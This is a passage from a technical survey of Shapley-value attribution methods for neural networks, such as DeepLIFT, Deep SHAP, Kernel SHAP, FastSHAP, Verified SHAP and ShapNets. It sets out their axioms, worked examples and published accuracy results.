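The attribution that takes the least computation is the network's gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature, which requires a single pass back through the layers. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) show how it can fail in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. A network can compute the earlier OR example as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. At the input (1, 1), lowering either feature alone does not change the output, so both slopes are zero, although the two features together raised the output from 0 to 1.

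Their method, DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures), compares the value of every unit at the input with its value at a reference input. Write $\Delta t$ for this difference at a unit $t$, and $C_i$ for the contribution of the unit's $i$-th input to it. The contributions must satisfy a rule called summation-to-delta, which had already appeared in a preprint, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016):

$$\sum_i C_i = \Delta t$$

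Dividing a contribution by the input's own difference gives a multiplier, which is a slope over a finite distance. Multipliers combine by the chain rule, as slopes do. The multiplier from a feature to the output is found by multiplying the multipliers along each path between them and adding the products. For a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight. For a function of one number, such as ReLU, the multiplier is the change in output divided by the change in input. Shrikumar and colleagues call this the Rescale rule.

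In the running example, with the input (1, 1, 0) and reference values of zero, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The weighted sum inside the ReLU rises from −1 to 1. Features 1 and 2 contribute 1 each.
2. The ReLU's output rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/2, and each feature contributes 0.5 to the unit.
3. The unit has a weight of 3, which makes 1.5 for each feature, and the term $2x_1$ adds 2 for feature 1.

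The result is (3.5, 1.5, 0), the same as the Shapley values, but they match only because the two features have equal weights inside the ReLU. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ also outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 for every other coalition, so symmetry requires 1/2 for each feature. The ReLU's input rises from −2 to 1, with feature 1 contributing 2 and feature 2 contributing 1, so DeepLIFT gives them 2/3 and 1/3. This violates consistency as well as symmetry, because the original unit and this one define the same game but get different attributions.

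The null player axiom can fail too. Consider the network

$$6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - 6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 2)$$

With the same input and reference values, its output is 0 for every coalition, so both features are null players. DeepLIFT attributes 3 − 4 = −1 to feature 1 and 3 − 2 = 1 to feature 2. These attributions add up to 0, as they should.

With the Rescale rule, DeepLIFT satisfies local accuracy, missingness and linearity. Its summation-to-delta property is local accuracy with the output at the reference as the constant. Missingness holds because each contribution is a multiplier times the feature's difference from its reference value, so a feature at its reference value contributes zero. Linearity holds for a weighted sum of networks that share a reference, because the last step of the combined network is a weighted sum.

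Shrikumar and colleagues knew that the Rescale rule could mislead. A network can compute the smaller of two numbers as $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At the input (5, 3) the output is 3, and the Rescale rule attributes all of it to feature 2, although neither feature can raise the minimum above zero while the other is zero. Their second rule, RevealCancel, separates the positive contributions to a unit from the negative ones, treats the two groups as players in a game, and gives each group its Shapley value. In this example, each feature receives the correct 1.5. RevealCancel doesn't help with $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, because both contributions are positive and fall in the same group.

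One test on handwritten digits used the attributions to choose up to 157 pixels (20% of the image) whose removal should turn one digit into another. RevealCancel did better than the Rescale rule, plain gradients and integrated gradients. On artificial DNA sequences, the Rescale rule sometimes missed one of two patterns that the network needed together, and using RevealCancel on the later, fully connected layer fixed this. Using RevealCancel on the earlier layers as well added noise, so the best combination was Rescale on the earlier layers and RevealCancel on the fully connected one. These tests measure whether the attributions find inputs that matter to the network, but they don't show how close the attributions are to Shapley values.

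### Deep SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP keeps DeepLIFT's backward pass but takes its multipliers from Shapley values. For a component $g$ of the network with inputs $y_j$, the multiplier is

$$m_j = \frac{\phi_j(g, y)}{y_j - \mathbb{E}[y_j]}$$

The components, such as weighted sums and functions of one number, have Shapley values that are easy to calculate. Lundberg and Lee also found a method for units that output the maximum of $M$ inputs, which takes time proportional to $M^2$ instead of $M2^M$.

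The Shapley values of each component are exact, but the chain rule doesn't combine them into exact values for the whole network. In $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, the values for the weighted sum are 2 and 1, and the value for the ReLU's single input is 1. These are all correct, but combining them gives the same incorrect 2/3 and 1/3 as before. Treating the weighted sum and the ReLU as one component would give the right answer, but would require evaluating coalitions of all the unit's inputs. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) distinguishes DeepLIFT's rules by how much they treat as one component. The Rescale rule explains only the nonlinear function exactly, while RevealCancel explains it together with the division of its inputs into two groups.

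More computing time doesn't remove this error. For this reason, Chen and colleagues describe the estimates from DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP as biased in their survey of algorithms. Averaging over many reference records, as Chen and colleagues do in their work on models in series, doesn't remove the error either, because the chain rule is unchanged. The survey also covers a rival method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, which passes uncertainty about the inputs through the layers. DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP support more types of layer than it does, and they remain attractive where speed matters more than accuracy.

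### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any model. It finds the additive explanation that best fits the values of the coalitions, by minimising

$$\sum_{S} w(S)\Bigl(v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, the coefficients of the best-fitting linear model are the Shapley values. An earlier method, LIME, fits a similar linear model but uses weights set by rule of thumb, so in general its coefficients aren't the Shapley values.

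The formula for the weights divides by zero for the empty coalition and the full one. Lundberg and Lee treat these two weights as infinite, which forces the explanation to match the values of both coalitions exactly. In practice the software sets $\phi_0 = v(\emptyset)$, constrains the attributions to add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, and fits them to the other coalitions.

With three features, the six remaining coalitions each have weight 1/3. Fitting all six in the running example gives (3.5, 1.5, 0). With many features, people fit only a sample of the coalitions. Suppose the sample contains only {1}, {2} and {3}, with values 2, 0 and 0. The closest attributions that add up to 5 are (3, 1, 1), because the constraint spreads the missing 3 units equally. Local accuracy holds exactly, but feature 3 gets an attribution of 1 even though it is at its reference value.

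Leaving feature 3 out of the regression restores missingness. In this example it also gives the exact answer, (3.5, 1.5), because the coalitions {1} and {2} leave 3 units to divide between the two remaining features. Kernel SHAP's estimates are seldom exact in larger problems, but their error, unlike Deep SHAP's, shrinks as the sample of coalitions grows.

### FastSHAP

Kernel SHAP solves a new regression for every input. *FastSHAP* (2021) moves the work into training, so that a second network, the explainer, returns all the attributions for an input in a single pass. As Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, restate the method, each training step draws an input $x$ and a random coalition $S$, and training minimises the average of

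$$\Bigl(v(S) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x)\Bigr)^2$$

where the empty coalition has a value of zero. This is Kernel SHAP's regression with a network in place of a separate list of numbers for each input. The explainer would give exact Shapley values if it were flexible enough to represent them and training found the best possible fit. A real explainer only comes close, so none of the axioms holds exactly, including local accuracy.

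FastSHAP repairs the sum by spreading whatever is left over equally among the $n$ features:

$$\phi_i' = \phi_i + \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(v(N) - \sum_{j}\phi_j\Bigr)$$

Suppose an explainer returns (3.2, 1.5, 0) in the running example. The attributions add up to 4.7, which is 0.3 short of the required total, so the correction adds 0.1 to each feature and gives (3.3, 1.6, 0.1). This restores local accuracy but violates missingness, because feature 3 is at its reference value and now has an attribution of 0.1. The correction also changes feature 2's attribution from the correct value of 1.5 to 1.6.

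The correction cannot increase the total squared error, because the true Shapley values have the correct sum and the correction moves the estimates to the nearest point with that sum. In this case the squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.06, but the total absolute error rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The correction also leaves the differences between the features' estimates unchanged, so it can't repair a wrong ranking.

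A better correction would spread the leftover only over the features that differ from their reference values. It would give (3.35, 1.65, 0), which has a squared error of 0.045 and satisfies missingness, though a feature that is present but has no effect could still get part of the leftover. Training can also include a penalty for a wrong sum, but the sum is then only approximately right.

A FastSHAP explainer also works only for a fixed list of features. This is a problem for networks that model physical systems such as air flow, where the measuring points can differ from one record to the next. Stiller and colleagues train an explainer to predict a density of credit over space, which the explainer can add up over any grid. On a model of heat flow, one explainer gave results comparable to a good sampling method's on both 8-by-8 and 16-by-16 grids.

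### What a sum check can detect

The SHAP software checks local accuracy by default when it computes Deep SHAP values. It adds the attributions to the average output for the reference records, compares the total with the network's output, and stops with an error if the two differ by more than a small tolerance.

Apart from rounding, the check usually fails because the network contains a type of layer for which the software has no rule. The software may then use the ordinary gradient, which doesn't satisfy summation-to-delta. If this happened to the ReLU in the running example, the multiplier would be 1, the slope at the input, instead of 1/2. The attributions would be (5, 3, 0), which sum to 8 instead of the output of 5, so the check would fail. A failure this large is good evidence that the attributions are wrong, but users who switch off the check won't see it.

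Passing the check is much weaker evidence, because the check tests only the sum of the attributions and leaves $n - 1$ of them free to take any value. In the running example, giving each feature 5/3 would pass. DeepLIFT's attributions of −1 and 1 would also pass for the network whose output never changes. For Kernel SHAP and the corrected version of FastSHAP, the check can't detect a poor estimate at all, because both methods force the attributions to have the right sum.

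Eilers and Jiang (2024), in *DeepCSHAP*, published measurements of this kind for a version of Deep SHAP that handles networks built on complex numbers, which are common in radar and medical imaging. They tested one network on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and another on radar images of three North American city areas:

| | MNIST digits | Radar images |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the sum | 0.0000098 | 0.0035 |
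| Average size of the output | 39.21 | 129.27 |
| Absent features with a nonzero attribution | 0% | 0% |

The errors in the sum are about one part in four million for the digits and one part in 37,000 for the radar images. Eilers and Jiang blame an adjustment for numerical stability taken from Deep SHAP. When an input's difference from its reference is below a millionth, dividing by it becomes unreliable, so the program uses the derivative instead. The zeros in the last row are expected because the method multiplies by a difference that is zero for these features.

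The measurements show that the program does what its formulas require, but the formulas guarantee less than Eilers and Jiang suggest. Their proof of the chain rule shows only that the contributions add up to the right total. They didn't test consistency or compare any attribution with an exact Shapley value, yet they cite the theoretical guarantees of Shapley values as a reason to use the method.

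Their other experiments are better evidence that the attributions are useful. In one, the network classified two radar patches at once, and the attributions for one patch's class should have fallen only on that patch's channels. DeepCSHAP came closer to this than several gradient-based methods.

### Provable bounds

The direct way to check an attribution is to compare it with the exact Shapley value, or at least with bounds that the exact value must lie within. Verified SHAP, the exact method by Boetius and colleagues mentioned earlier, computes such bounds with techniques developed to prove that a network behaves safely for a whole range of inputs.

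The basic technique is to pass ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. In the running example, letting the switch for feature 2 be anywhere between 0 and 1 gives bounds on the Shapley value of feature 1. If feature 1 is present, the ReLU's input lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 2 and 5. If feature 1 is absent, the ReLU's input is at most 0 and the output is exactly 0. Feature 1 therefore adds between 2 and 5 to every coalition, so its Shapley value lies in the same range.

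The program then narrows the range by splitting the coalitions into those without feature 2, where feature 1 adds exactly 2, and those with it, where feature 1 adds exactly 5. A group of coalitions defined by fixing $s$ features, $r$ of them as present, has a total Shapley weight of

$$\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}$$

This is 1/2 for both groups, so the Shapley value is exactly 3.5. Feature 3 never has to be split, because its switch makes no difference. A linear model needs no splitting, and neither does a group of coalitions that stays within one linear piece of a ReLU network.

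On real networks, Boetius and colleagues use linear functions as limits, which are usually tighter than plain ranges. They bound all the features together and first split the groups that contribute most to the remaining uncertainty. The table gives the median times for ten inputs from each data set, using marginal averages over 100 records and a ten-minute time limit. "Within 10%" means that, for every feature, the midpoint of the bounds is off by at most 10% of the network's output.

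| Data set | Features | Units in each hidden layer | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 22 | 8 | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Default | 23 | 64, 64, 64 | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 25 | 32, 32 | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel | 27 | 8, 8 | 37 s | 322 s | not reached |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 32, 32 | 49 s | 322 s | not reached |
| Annealing | 38 | 32, 32 | 269 s | not reached | not reached |
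| Sonar | 60 | 32, 32 | 13 s | not reached | not reached |

Boetius and colleagues call bounds within 10% tight, which is a loose standard when there are many features. If an output were divided equally among 60 features, each would get less than 2%, so an error of 10% could leave even the sign of most attributions unclear. In a separate test on one sonar input, the bounds came within 1.13% after 400 seconds, which is much more informative.

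For networks trained on the mushroom data with a single hidden layer of between 1 and 32,768 units, the running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. Most of these networks classified the mushrooms equally well and probably computed similar functions, so the result may not carry over to harder tasks. On three other data sets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, the method failed to reach even the 10% bounds, although one of those networks had just two hidden layers of four units. Replacing ReLU with a smooth function also slows the method down. A mushroom network took 670 seconds with the hyperbolic tangent, compared with 25 seconds with ReLU.

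All these networks are tiny by current standards. The largest were small image classifiers, and their pixels had to be grouped into blocks. But the running time for a particular network is fairly predictable, because the width of the first bounds correlates strongly with the number of splits that follow.

Bounds can expose errors that a sum check misses, because an estimate outside the bounds must be wrong even if the exact value is still unknown. In the running example, the bounds for feature 3 start at −5 and 5, but both reach 0 once the program has split the coalitions on features 1 and 2. This rules out the 0.1 from FastSHAP's correction.

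Boetius and colleagues also used their exact values to test the estimators. On the mushroom, default and auto data, both Kernel SHAP and the newer TreeMSR ran out of graphics memory before they could match the accuracy of Verified SHAP. A single run of either was much faster but did not show how large its error was. Repeating Kernel SHAP 100 times to measure the spread took 346 seconds on the mushroom data, compared with 25 seconds for the exact values. LeverageSHAP, a variant that samples coalitions differently, was more accurate than Kernel SHAP. TreeMSR's accuracy varied widely between data sets, which earlier tests on tree models had not shown.

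## 2021: networks built from Shapley values

Estimators such as Deep SHAP and Kernel SHAP explain a finished network. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) instead builds the explanation into the network. Its ShapNets compute Shapley values in their hidden layers and add them up to make the prediction, so every prediction comes with an attribution. This avoids a slow calculation afterwards and lets the attributions influence training. Simple additive models also have both advantages, but they do badly on data such as images, where interactions between features matter.

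### The Shapley transform

The building block of a ShapNet is the Shapley transform. It takes an input $x$ and a function $f$ with one or more outputs, and returns a table with a row for each feature and a column for each output. Each entry is a Shapley value:

$$[\Omega(x, f)]_{i,j} = \phi_i(f_j, x)$$

Wang and colleagues call this table a Shapley representation. They use fixed reference values, a convention that Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley. The running example has one output, so its representation at the input (1, 1, 0) is the single column (3.5, 1.5, 0).

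A feature may consist of several numbers, such as the three in a colour pixel. The transform switches these on and off together, so the pixel gets one attribution per output instead of three. Transforms can therefore be applied one after another. A transform with 128 outputs gives each pixel 128 numbers, which the next transform takes together as the pixel's value.

The representation contains more information than the output. The running example also gives 5 at the input (1.6, 0, 0), where only feature 1 differs from its reference value. The representation there is (5, 0, 0), so a later layer can respond differently to the two inputs, which it couldn't do if it received only the number 5.

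### Modules with few inputs

For an unrestricted function of $d$ features, the transform needs $2^d$ evaluations. Boetius and colleagues note that computing exact Shapley values for neural networks is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle. Wang and colleagues therefore restrict the function. A Shapley module applies the transform to a small network that reads at most $k$ features, usually between 2 and 4. The other features are null players for that network, so their attributions are zero and need no calculation.

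A module with two inputs runs its small network four times, once for each coalition, so ShapNets need roughly four times as much computation as ordinary networks with the same number of parameters. A module with three inputs needs eight runs, and one with four inputs needs sixteen. The small network can be arbitrarily complicated, since its size affects the computation per run but not the number of runs.

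With $m$ modules the total is $m2^k$ runs, which is proportional to $m$ for a fixed $k$. Thirty features form 435 pairs, so a module for each pair would take 1,740 runs of a small network, whereas an unrestricted network with 30 features has about a billion coalitions.

### Shallow ShapNets

A single module uses only a small part of the input, so a ShapNet combines many modules. Their inputs can overlap, as when three modules use features {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. Wang and colleagues prove that a linear transformation of a Shapley representation is the Shapley representation of another function, so the modules' attributions can be added.

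To see why, let $Z$ be the representation of a function with outputs $f_1, \dots, f_c$, and let $A$ be a matrix of weights $a_{kj}$. Apply $A$ to every feature's row. Feature $i$'s new entry for output $k$ is then

$$\sum_j a_{kj}\,\phi_i(f_j, x) = \phi_i\Bigl(\sum_j a_{kj} f_j,\; x\Bigr)$$

by the linearity of the Shapley value. The right-hand side is the Shapley value of feature $i$ for output $k$ of the function $Af$. So the transformed table is the representation of $Af$. The argument requires the same weights for every feature, a condition that becomes important when there is more than one layer.

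A Shallow ShapNet runs its modules in parallel, combines their attributions linearly, and sums the results over all features to get its prediction. One could build the running example this way, with the ReLU term in a module that takes features 1 and 2 and the other terms in a module that takes features 1 and 3.

The attributions are the exact Shapley values of the network's own output. Write $\tilde f$ for the combined function of all the modules. By the lemma, the attributions are the Shapley values of $\tilde f$, and their sum is

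$$G(x) = \tilde f(x) - \tilde f(r)$$

The constant $\tilde f(r)$ cancels out of every marginal contribution, so $G$ and $\tilde f$ have the same Shapley values. Wang and colleagues leave the constant out of their proof and state that $G$ equals $\tilde f$, which is true only if $\tilde f(r) = 0$. The theorem still holds, but without the constant, a ShapNet always outputs zero when every feature is at its reference value. A ShapNet classifier therefore gives all classes the same probability at that point unless someone adds a constant to each logit.

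The design that makes a Shallow ShapNet's Shapley values exact also limits the size of the interactions it can represent. If every module reads two features, neither the modules nor their sum can have a three-feature interaction. Such a network can't compute $x_1x_2x_3$, which has a three-feature interaction of 1 at the input (1, 1, 1). In effect, a Shallow ShapNet is an additive model with interaction terms, and its attributions are available at every step of training.

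### Deep ShapNets

To allow larger interactions, Wang and colleagues apply several transforms in a row:

$$Z^{(1)} = \Omega(x, f^{(1)}), \qquad Z^{(\ell)} = \Omega(Z^{(\ell-1)}, f^{(\ell)}), \qquad H(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} Z^{(L)}_i$$

Each feature keeps its own row from the first layer to the last. The rows of the last layer are the attributions, and their sum is the prediction $H(x)$. The reference values for the first layer depend on the application. For all later layers they are 0, because the first layer outputs a row of zeros for any feature at its reference value.

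The modules stay small because each layer pairs the features differently. With eight features, the first layer can pair 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on. The next layer pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, and the last pairs 1 with 5 and 2 with 6. The row for feature 1 depends on two features after one layer, four after two layers, and all eight after three. This arrangement, called a butterfly, comes from the fast Fourier transform. With 16 features it needs four layers of eight modules, for a total of 128 runs of a small network instead of 65,536.

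For images, Wang and colleagues adapted the convolution, the standard operation in image networks, which applies the same small function to patches across the image. They replaced that function with a Shapley module and returned each pixel's share to its position, adding the shares where patches overlapped. Image networks usually merge neighbouring positions, but here every pixel needs its own row. The networks instead had seven layers in which the pixels of a patch were spaced increasingly far apart, from 1 position in the first layer to 13 in the last.

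Local accuracy holds by definition, since the prediction is the sum of the attributions. The constant is also right only if the output is zero when all the features are absent, which follows from missingness.

Wang and colleagues prove missingness by induction over the layers. Suppose $x_i = r_i$. Switching feature $i$ on in the first layer then leaves the input of every module unchanged, so all its marginal contributions are zero and its row $Z^{(1)}_i$ contains only zeros. If the row is zero after layer $\ell - 1$, it stays zero after layer $\ell$, because the reference value in that layer is zero and switching the feature on changes nothing. The row is therefore zero in the last layer.

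The second step depends on the zero references. If a later layer computed $z^2$ with a reference value of 1, an absent feature, whose row is 0, would get an attribution of $0 - 1 = -1$ instead of 0.

### Why depth makes the attributions inexact

Take the running example as the first layer of a Deep ShapNet. Let the second layer be a module with three inputs that adds up the rows and squares the total, $f^{(2)}(z) = (z_1 + z_2 + z_3)^2$. The whole network then computes $f(x)^2$, which is 25 at the input (1, 1, 0). The second layer starts from the rows 3.5, 1.5 and 0. It represents the absence of a feature by setting that feature's row to zero, which isn't the same as removing the feature from the original input:

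| Features present | Value in the second layer | Value in the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 3.5² = 12.25 | 2² = 4 |
| {2} | 1.5² = 2.25 | 0² = 0 |
| {1, 2} | 5² = 25 | 5² = 25 |

In the second layer, feature 1 adds 12.25 to the empty coalition and 22.75 to {2}, for an average of 17.5. Feature 2 adds 2.25 to the empty coalition and 12.75 to {1}, for an average of 7.5. The network's attributions are therefore (17.5, 7.5, 0). In the whole network, feature 1 adds 4 and 25, while feature 2 adds 0 and 21, so the exact Shapley values are (14.5, 10.5, 0). Both sets of attributions sum to 25.

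The discrepancy arises because the row for feature 1 includes half of its interaction with feature 2. When the second layer sets the row for feature 2 to zero, it keeps 3.5 for feature 1, but feature 1 would produce only 2 if feature 2 were really absent. The proportional rule for models in series would give the same error, since it would also divide the 25 in the ratio 3.5 to 1.5.

Squaring isn't essential to the problem. Let the second layer compute $z_1 - z_2 + z_3$ instead. For inputs between 0 and 1, the rows are

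$$Z_1 = 2x_1 + 1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad Z_2 = 1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad Z_3 = x_3$$

The ReLU terms cancel, and the network computes $2x_1 + x_3$. Feature 2 has no effect on this output, so the exact Shapley values at (1, 1, 0) are (2, 0, 0). But the network's attributions are (3.5, −1.5, 0). The second layer is linear, but the lemma doesn't apply because the row for feature 2 has a different weight from the others.

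This example violates both the null player axiom and consistency. A Shallow ShapNet can compute $2x_1 + x_3$ directly, with attributions of (2, 0, 0). The features have the same marginal contributions in both networks, so consistency requires the same attributions.

Depth also makes the reference values part of the model. In a Shallow ShapNet, a new reference shifts the output by a constant, so one can choose a reference after training or average over many. In a Deep ShapNet, a new reference can change the prediction itself. With the squaring layer and a reference of (1, 1, 0), the output at (1, 1, 0) would be 0 instead of 25. To compare the same prediction with a different reference, one has to compute the attributions post hoc.

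### Accuracy of the predictions

Wang and colleagues tested ShapNets on three tables of data. One was synthetic, with 16 features between −0.5 and 0.5 and a target equal to the product of all the features plus the sum of their squares, with a little noise. The others were a classification of yeast proteins from 8 features and a diagnosis of breast cancer from 30. They compared the ShapNets with a GAM and with two ordinary networks, one that needed about as much computation as a ShapNet and one with about as many parameters. The results are averages over 50 runs:

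| Model | Synthetic (loss) | Yeast (accuracy) | Breast cancer (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ShapNet | 0.00337 | 58.5% | 95.9% |
| Shallow ShapNet | 0.00311 | 57.7% | 95.8% |
| Ordinary network, same computation | 0.00393 | 57.6% | 96.6% |
| Ordinary network, same parameters | 0.00662 | 57.5% | 97.1% |
| GAM | 0.00336 | 59.7% | 96.9% |

The ShapNets did about as well as the ordinary networks, but these tasks are a weak test of a design meant to handle interactions. The GAM, which models no interactions, did at least as well as the Deep ShapNet on all three. This is unsurprising on the synthetic data, where the target is for practical purposes a sum of squares. Its interaction term, a product of 16 numbers no larger than 0.5, is at most $2^{-16}$, or about 0.000015, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05.

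Images are a better test, and there Wang and colleagues used only Deep ShapNets. The comparison network was a convolutional network with the same number of layers, channels and parameters:

| Images | Deep ShapNet | Comparable network | Best published model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.50% | 99.17% | 99.84% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 91.95% | 91.68% | 96.91% |
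| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 82.06% | 79.96% | 99.70% |

The Deep ShapNets were slightly ahead of the comparable networks, perhaps because they did more computation for the same number of parameters. They were far behind the best model of the time on CIFAR-10. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues summed up the accuracy of ShapNets as "Not as good, but not bad either". (When Chen and colleagues ran the released code for their 2023 paper on HarsanyiNet, the best of ten runs on CIFAR-10 reached 73.5% for Deep ShapNets and 20.5% for Shallow ones.)

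### Distance from the exact values

Wang and colleagues checked the attributions against the exact Shapley values of the same networks. They took the total absolute error over all features and divided it by the sum of the exact values and by the number of features. On the yeast data, the average error was 0.00000022 for the Shallow ShapNets, which is just rounding error, and 0.0504 for the Deep ShapNets.

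That looks small, but it is an error per feature. With eight features, the total error is about 40% of the amount being divided. The table converts the other results for Deep ShapNets in the same way:

| Data | ShapNet's own attributions | Kernel SHAP, 77 samples | Kernel SHAP, default samples | Deep SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 8% | 8% | 0.5% | 5,900% |
| Yeast | 40% | 12% | 0% | 250% |
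| Breast cancer | 50% | 110% | 12% | 360% |

The built-in attributions were much closer to the exact values than Deep SHAP's. Deep SHAP's error on the synthetic data was so large that the software may not have handled these unusual networks properly. The built-in attributions were more accurate than Kernel SHAP with 77 samples on one data set, less accurate on another and about equal on the third. Kernel SHAP was more accurate on all three when it used its default of roughly 2,000 samples. It had no error on the yeast data because eight features have only 256 coalitions, so it could evaluate every one.

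These averages may be misleading. The standard deviation of the yeast errors was twice their mean, so a typical error may be well below 40%. But the measure divides by a sum that can be negative, so positive and negative errors can cancel. This seems to have happened with 100 untrained Deep ShapNets, whose average error was 0.0000013 with a standard deviation of 0.73, which would be impossible if all the errors were positive. For the two larger data sets, the "exact" values were themselves Kernel SHAP estimates from 65,536 samples.

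Wang and colleagues also tested the attributions on MNIST by removing pixels. The Deep ShapNet's attributions were better than DeepLIFT, Deep SHAP and three gradient-based methods at picking out pixels whose removal would turn one digit into another. They were also best at finding the pixels that contributed most to a prediction, and second best at finding those that contributed least. This is good evidence that the attributions identify pixels that matter to the network's predictions, though the comparison didn't include Kernel SHAP or any other sampling method.

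The speed advantage of a ShapNet's built-in attributions depends on which network the other methods explain. On an untrained Deep ShapNet with 16 features, Deep SHAP took about twice as long as the built-in attributions, and Kernel SHAP with default settings took 29 times as long. But on an ordinary network with the same number of parameters, Deep SHAP took less than half as long as the ShapNet's built-in attributions, and Kernel SHAP with 77 samples took two-thirds as long. In this test, the ShapNet had no more parameters than an ordinary network with 11 layers of 123 units, but it ran about as slowly as one with 8 layers of 1,800, evidently because its many small modules use the processor inefficiently.

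### Penalties during training

Because the attributions are part of the network, a penalty on them can be part of the training objective. Wang and colleagues tried two:

$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda \sum_i |\phi_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{prediction loss} + \lambda \max_i |\phi_i|$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising the sum pushes many attributions towards zero, so that the prediction rests on few features. Penalising the maximum spreads the credit more evenly. Wang and colleagues suggest this for security, where no single sensor should be able to decide the outcome because an attacker might control it. Other researchers had already penalised explanations based on gradients, but some of those methods require second derivatives or several extra runs of the network for each explanation. A ShapNet needs neither.

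On the breast cancer data, penalising the sum raised the sparsity of the attributions, roughly the proportion that are zero, from 0.21 to 0.84, while accuracy stayed at 96.0%. On the yeast data, the same penalty made almost no attributions zero. Penalising the maximum made the attributions more even on both datasets and changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point. On MNIST, both penalties often made the network less sensitive to the removal of pixels, which suggests that they changed its behaviour as well as its explanations.

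In a Deep ShapNet, though, a penalty can also change the attributions without changing the function. For the two ways of computing $2x_1 + x_3$, the absolute attributions at the input (1, 1, 0) sum to 5 in the two-layer network and to 2 in the direct one, so training could reduce the penalty by moving from the first to the second while every prediction stayed the same. In the security example, the largest attribution would fall from 3.5 to 2 with no gain in security. A penalty on exact Shapley values can't be reduced without changing the function, because they depend only on the function.

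### Pruning

The induction that proves missingness can also start from any later layer, so if a feature's row is zero after some layer, it stays zero in all the layers that follow. A module whose inputs are all zero can be skipped because its output must be zero. Which modules can be skipped depends on the input, so the network could do less computation on an image with a lot of irrelevant background. Exact zeros are rare in practice, and Wang and colleagues treat any row below a small threshold as zero.

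Wang and colleagues tested this on MNIST by setting rows to zero one pixel at a time, starting with the smallest. They could remove most rows with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing rows in early layers did at least as much harm as removing them in later ones, because a removed pixel stays removed. Networks trained with a penalty on the sum of absolute values in every layer tolerated pruning best. Wang and colleagues left measuring the computing time saved by pruning to future work. They also suggested training a network with more modules than it needs and gradually removing those whose inputs stay near zero, as a way to learn which features should interact.

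A feature can affect the output even when its row is all zeros. Suppose the first layer computes $2x_1 - x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, and the second layer adds the rows and squares the total. At the input (1, 1), feature 2 lowers the first layer's output by 1 when it is alone and raises it by 1 when feature 1 is present. These effects average to zero, so the rows are 3 and 0, and the network's attributions are (9, 0). The exact values are (6, 3). Removing feature 2 would reduce the output from 9 to 4, but once a feature's row reaches zero, its attribution stays zero in all later layers.

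### Local accuracy and missingness without consistency

Some methods before ShapNets also guaranteed local accuracy and missingness. Lundberg and Lee had noted that all the additive methods they reviewed satisfied missingness, and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule satisfies both properties. According to Lundberg and colleagues, so does Saabas's method for decision trees, the one that gave a cough less credit when the cough became more important. The two properties therefore don't guarantee that a feature's credit moves in the same direction as its importance.

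Many attributions can satisfy both properties. In the two-layer network that computes $2x_1 + x_3$, for example, (3.5, −1.5, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (−10, 12, 0) all satisfy them at the input (1, 1, 0).

Missingness can also place no constraint on attributions, as happened for the original pixels in the MNIST experiments. The reference value for a pixel was 0 after standardisation, which corresponds to a brightness of 33.3 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Pixels have whole-number brightnesses, so none ever equalled the reference. Wang and colleagues chose this reference so that the black background could receive credit.

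Any network that ends by adding up one number per feature has local accuracy, but those numbers may not resemble Shapley values. In *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, Sena and Azevedo (2026) found that a network with only this additive structure agreed poorly with Kernel SHAP, with an $R^2$ of 0.18. The $R^2$ was 0.96 when training also pushed the network's attributions towards Shapley values.

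In Deep ShapNets, each layer computes exact Shapley values for its own inputs. *Towards Faithful Neural Network Intrinsic Interpretation with Shapley Additive Self-Attribution* (2023) objects that this gives Shapley attributions for the layers but not for the model. The objection applies to Deep ShapNets but not to Shallow ones. The survey by Chen and colleagues likewise lists Shallow ShapNets as unbiased and Deep ShapNets as biased, though less so than DeepLIFT.

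The guarantees still have some practical value. The attributions always pass a sum check, they don't vary between calculations as sampled estimates do, and a feature at its reference value never gets credit, as it can with FastSHAP's correction. That may be enough for finding the pixels that matter in an image, but not for telling a loan applicant which factor counted most or for showing that a model ignores a feature, because a Deep ShapNet can give credit to a null player and none to a feature that matters. Those uses require a Shallow ShapNet, if pairs or small groups of features can predict well enough, or a separate calculation of the Deep ShapNet's Shapley values, as for any other network. For the yeast classifier, that calculation takes 256 runs.

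## 2021 to 2026: other network structures that make attribution exact

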